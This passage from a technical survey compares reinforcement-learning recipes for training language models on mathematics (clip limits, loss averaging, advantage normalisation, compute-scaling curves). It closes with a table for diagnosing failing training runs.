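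Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested changes one at a time under the same conditions because published advice was contradictory. They used base and *aligned* versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The aligned versions had already had further training. The training sets contained 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems.

| Change | Where it helped | Where it didn't |
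|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clip limit | aligned models | base models, which sometimes got worse |
| Averaging the loss per token | base models | aligned models, which mostly did better with per-answer averaging |
| Leaving out cut-off answers | length limit of 8,000 tokens | length limit of 20,000 tokens |
| Not dividing by the standard deviation | easy problems | hard problems, where it made no difference |

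Changing the clip limit could have little effect on the base models because only about 0.3% of their updates reached it. In the aligned models, a limit of 20% mostly restricted words that start a new step in the reasoning, such as "therefore", "if" and "but". A limit of 28% mostly affected common words such as "is" and "the". The best limit was 28% for the larger aligned model and 32%, the highest value tested, for the smaller one.

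The effect of not marking cut-off answers wrong depends on what the token limit cuts off. At 20,000 tokens, many of the cut-off answers were endless repetition. At 8,000, more of them were unfinished reasoning, and marking it wrong would have misled the model. DAPO's six-point gain at a limit of 20,480 tokens doesn't fit this explanation well, but the models differ in size, and the larger one may have written more long answers worth protecting from a penalty. The EasyPPO experiments also showed that not marking cut-off answers wrong can remove any incentive for the model to finish.

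Dividing by the standard deviation changes advantages more on easy problems than on hard ones. If 1% of the answers in a large batch are wrong, the standard deviation over the batch is about 0.1, so the division gives each wrong answer an advantage of about −10 instead of about −1. On hard problems, with half the answers right, the division only doubles the advantages.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, because this reduces the size of the updates. But when only 1% of the batch's answers are wrong, it makes them larger. A single failure among eight answers gets an advantage of −2.65 with the group's standard deviation and −8.8 with the batch's. Their recommendation makes sense when success rates differ a lot across the batch, but it is hard to reconcile with their own finding about easy data.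 The method beat GRPO and DAPO in their tests when combined with per-token averaging.

The study gives limited evidence about which recipe is better. The shaded bands around its curves show how much a single run oscillates, not how much repeated runs differ. The aligned models also gained only about two points from any of the training, which leaves little room for one recipe to beat another.

### Speed and ceiling

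A recipe that leads early in training can lose later. To separate the two, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours and fitted a curve to each run:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is accuracy on held-out problems after an amount of compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ the steepness of the climb. Suppose two recipes start at 30% with $B = 1.5$. One has a ceiling of 52% and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 61% and needs 4,000:

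| GPU-hours | Lower ceiling, faster | Higher ceiling, slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.0% | 33.4% |
| 4,000 | 49.6% | 45.5% |
| 16,000 | 51.7% | 57.6% |

Anyone who stopped the comparison at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe.

Khatri and colleagues changed one thing at a time in a GRPO-like baseline, using an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. Computing the output layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between sampler and trainer, raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's clipped loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised it by a large margin. Leaving empty groups out of the average and retiring problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time gave smaller improvements. Normalising advantages by group, by batch or not at all worked about equally well. Sending new weights to the sampler after every update mainly made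 training faster, because less hardware stood idle.

They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then put back one old choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Hardly any of these reversals changed the ceiling. Even going back to 16-bit numbers made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although moving away from them had earlier seemed to add nine points.

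This is probably because several changes protect against the same problem. A 32-bit output layer reduces errors in the probability ratios, and CISPO limits the harm they can do, so each helps less when the recipe already includes the other. The 32-bit output layer still helped ScaleRL on a larger mixture-of-experts model, where mismatch is worse.

The versions differed more in speed. With DAPO's loss, $B$ was 1.77 instead of 2.01. But Khatri and colleagues calculated these values after giving all versions the same average ceiling, so any small difference in ceiling shows up as a difference in speed. The uncertainty of the ceiling was about 0.02, based on three repeats of ScaleRL, so the test can't rule out effects on the ceiling smaller than that.

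Larger batches and a length limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 both slowed early progress but raised ScaleRL's ceiling. With small batches, accuracy stopped improving on other tests even while it kept rising on problems like those in training. Changing the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32, with the same total batch size, made almost no difference.

The best evidence for the method is that a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run closely matched the run's course up to 100,000. This shows that stable runs are predictable, but the curve can't be used to predict a collapse, because an unstable run departs from it. The work also concerns verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics. A learned reward that the policy can exploit would need a curve that rises and then falls.

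### Why published fixes are hard to compare

Most ablations use one run per setting, so they can miss failures that occur only in some runs. Two of Huang and colleagues' four small runs failed. If half of all runs fail and a useless fix is tested with one run with it and one without, there is a 25% chance that only the run without the fix fails, making the fix look effective. With three runs of each kind, the chance that all three runs without the fix fail and all three with it survive is 1.6%.

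Small tests add more noise. If a model with 40% accuracy answers each of 30 problems once, the standard error is 9 points. With 32 answers per problem, sampling noise contributes at most 1.6 points, or 2.2 for the difference between two models. Both limits exceed the one point that DAPO gained from per-token averaging, and extra answers don't reduce the variation between training runs. Verma reports a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 questions to 500. Researchers also rarely publish failed runs, so readers see the luckier results.

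Many of the studies also use only Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), the source of the rise in Qwen 2.5's code reasoning described earlier, showed that random rewards improved some Qwen models. A new reward may therefore raise a Qwen model's score even if it contains no useful information.

PPO's clip can make random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, such as Qwen 2.5's code reasoning. Without the clip, random rewards would have no effect on average, because each token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. The clip can upset this balance after the first update on a batch. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7, the ratio of new to old probability is 0.78, which is below the lower limit. The clip then removes the push from negative advantages but keeps the push from positive ones, so random rewards raise the token's probability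 on average. This token can never reach the upper limit of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Unlikely tokens can reach either limit, and the clip then leaves only the push back towards their old probabilities.

That explanation can't account for every gain from reinforcement learning, such as the one on Prakash and Buvanesh's graph task. It helps to include a run with random rewards as a control and to repeat the main comparison on a second family of models. Guessing can also mislead. Liu and colleagues removed many true-or-false questions from their training data because models reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

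Differences in training data may matter more than any of these changes. Lambert considers data the largest factor in whether reinforcement learning succeeds, and when two papers report different results for a clip limit, their models were usually trained on different problems.

### Diagnosing a failing run

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, argue that no single measurement reliably shows how close a run is to collapse. Their PPO evidence comes from a simulated robot, but the language-model runs in this section suggest the same. Each row of the table therefore pairs a pattern in the curves with a check that can rule out other causes. In the last column, "tests" means controlled comparisons, and "reports" means practitioners' experience or reasoning without one.

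| What the curves show | Likely cause | Check that separates it from rivals | First change to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward near zero, KL divergence near zero | almost no answer earns a reward | run the answer check on known right answers; if they pass, count groups with equal rewards | repair the check, or train briefly on demonstrations | tests for demonstrations, reports for the check |
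| Reward rises, held-out score falls | the policy is exploiting the reward | plot each part of the reward separately and read the highest-scoring answers | return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the reward; with a learned reward, also raise the KL penalty | tests for the pattern and the penalty, reports for the check |
| Reward above zero, share of solved tasks flat | extra rewards pay for activity, or the task is out of reach | sample many attempts per task and count full successes | remove the extras; if there are no successes, use easier tasks that need the same skill | reports; tests on artificial tasks for easier versions |
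| Entropy falls towards zero and answers become alike | updates keep favouring tokens that were already likely | compare accuracy on one attempt with accuracy on many | raise the upper clip limit to 28% | tests, with results that vary by model |
| Entropy climbs and the text becomes incoherent | the entropy bonus is too strong or the upper clip limit too loose | restart from a good checkpoint without the bonus, then with the ordinary limit | remove the bonus or make it adjustable | tests |
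| More and more answers reach the length limit | the model fails to stop, or the limit is too short | read cut-off answers for repetition or unfinished reasoning, and confirm that training includes the end marker | for repetition, penalise cut-off answers; for unfinished reasoning, raise the limit | mixed tests for penalties, reports for the marker |
| Under PPO, long reasoning shrinks and accuracy falls | the critic favours early tokens | plot the average advantage by token position, and rule out a length term in the reward | pretrain the critic and train it with $\lambda = 1$ | tests, mostly from one company |
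| Probability ratios differ from 1 before the first update | dropout, or a mismatch between sampler and trainer | have the trainer compute the same answer twice; if its own results differ, suspect dropout | switch off dropout, or compute the output layer in 32 bits | reports for dropout, tests for precision |
| Stable at first, then a sudden collapse in an asynchronous run | samples are too old | repeat from a checkpoint with a fresh sampler for every update | halve the learning rate | tests, with one run per setting |
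| A gain disappears when someone repeats the evaluation | noise in the test or between runs | repeat the test with identical sampling settings and more questions, then train with another seed | none until the gain holds up | tests for variation between seeds, reports for the rest |
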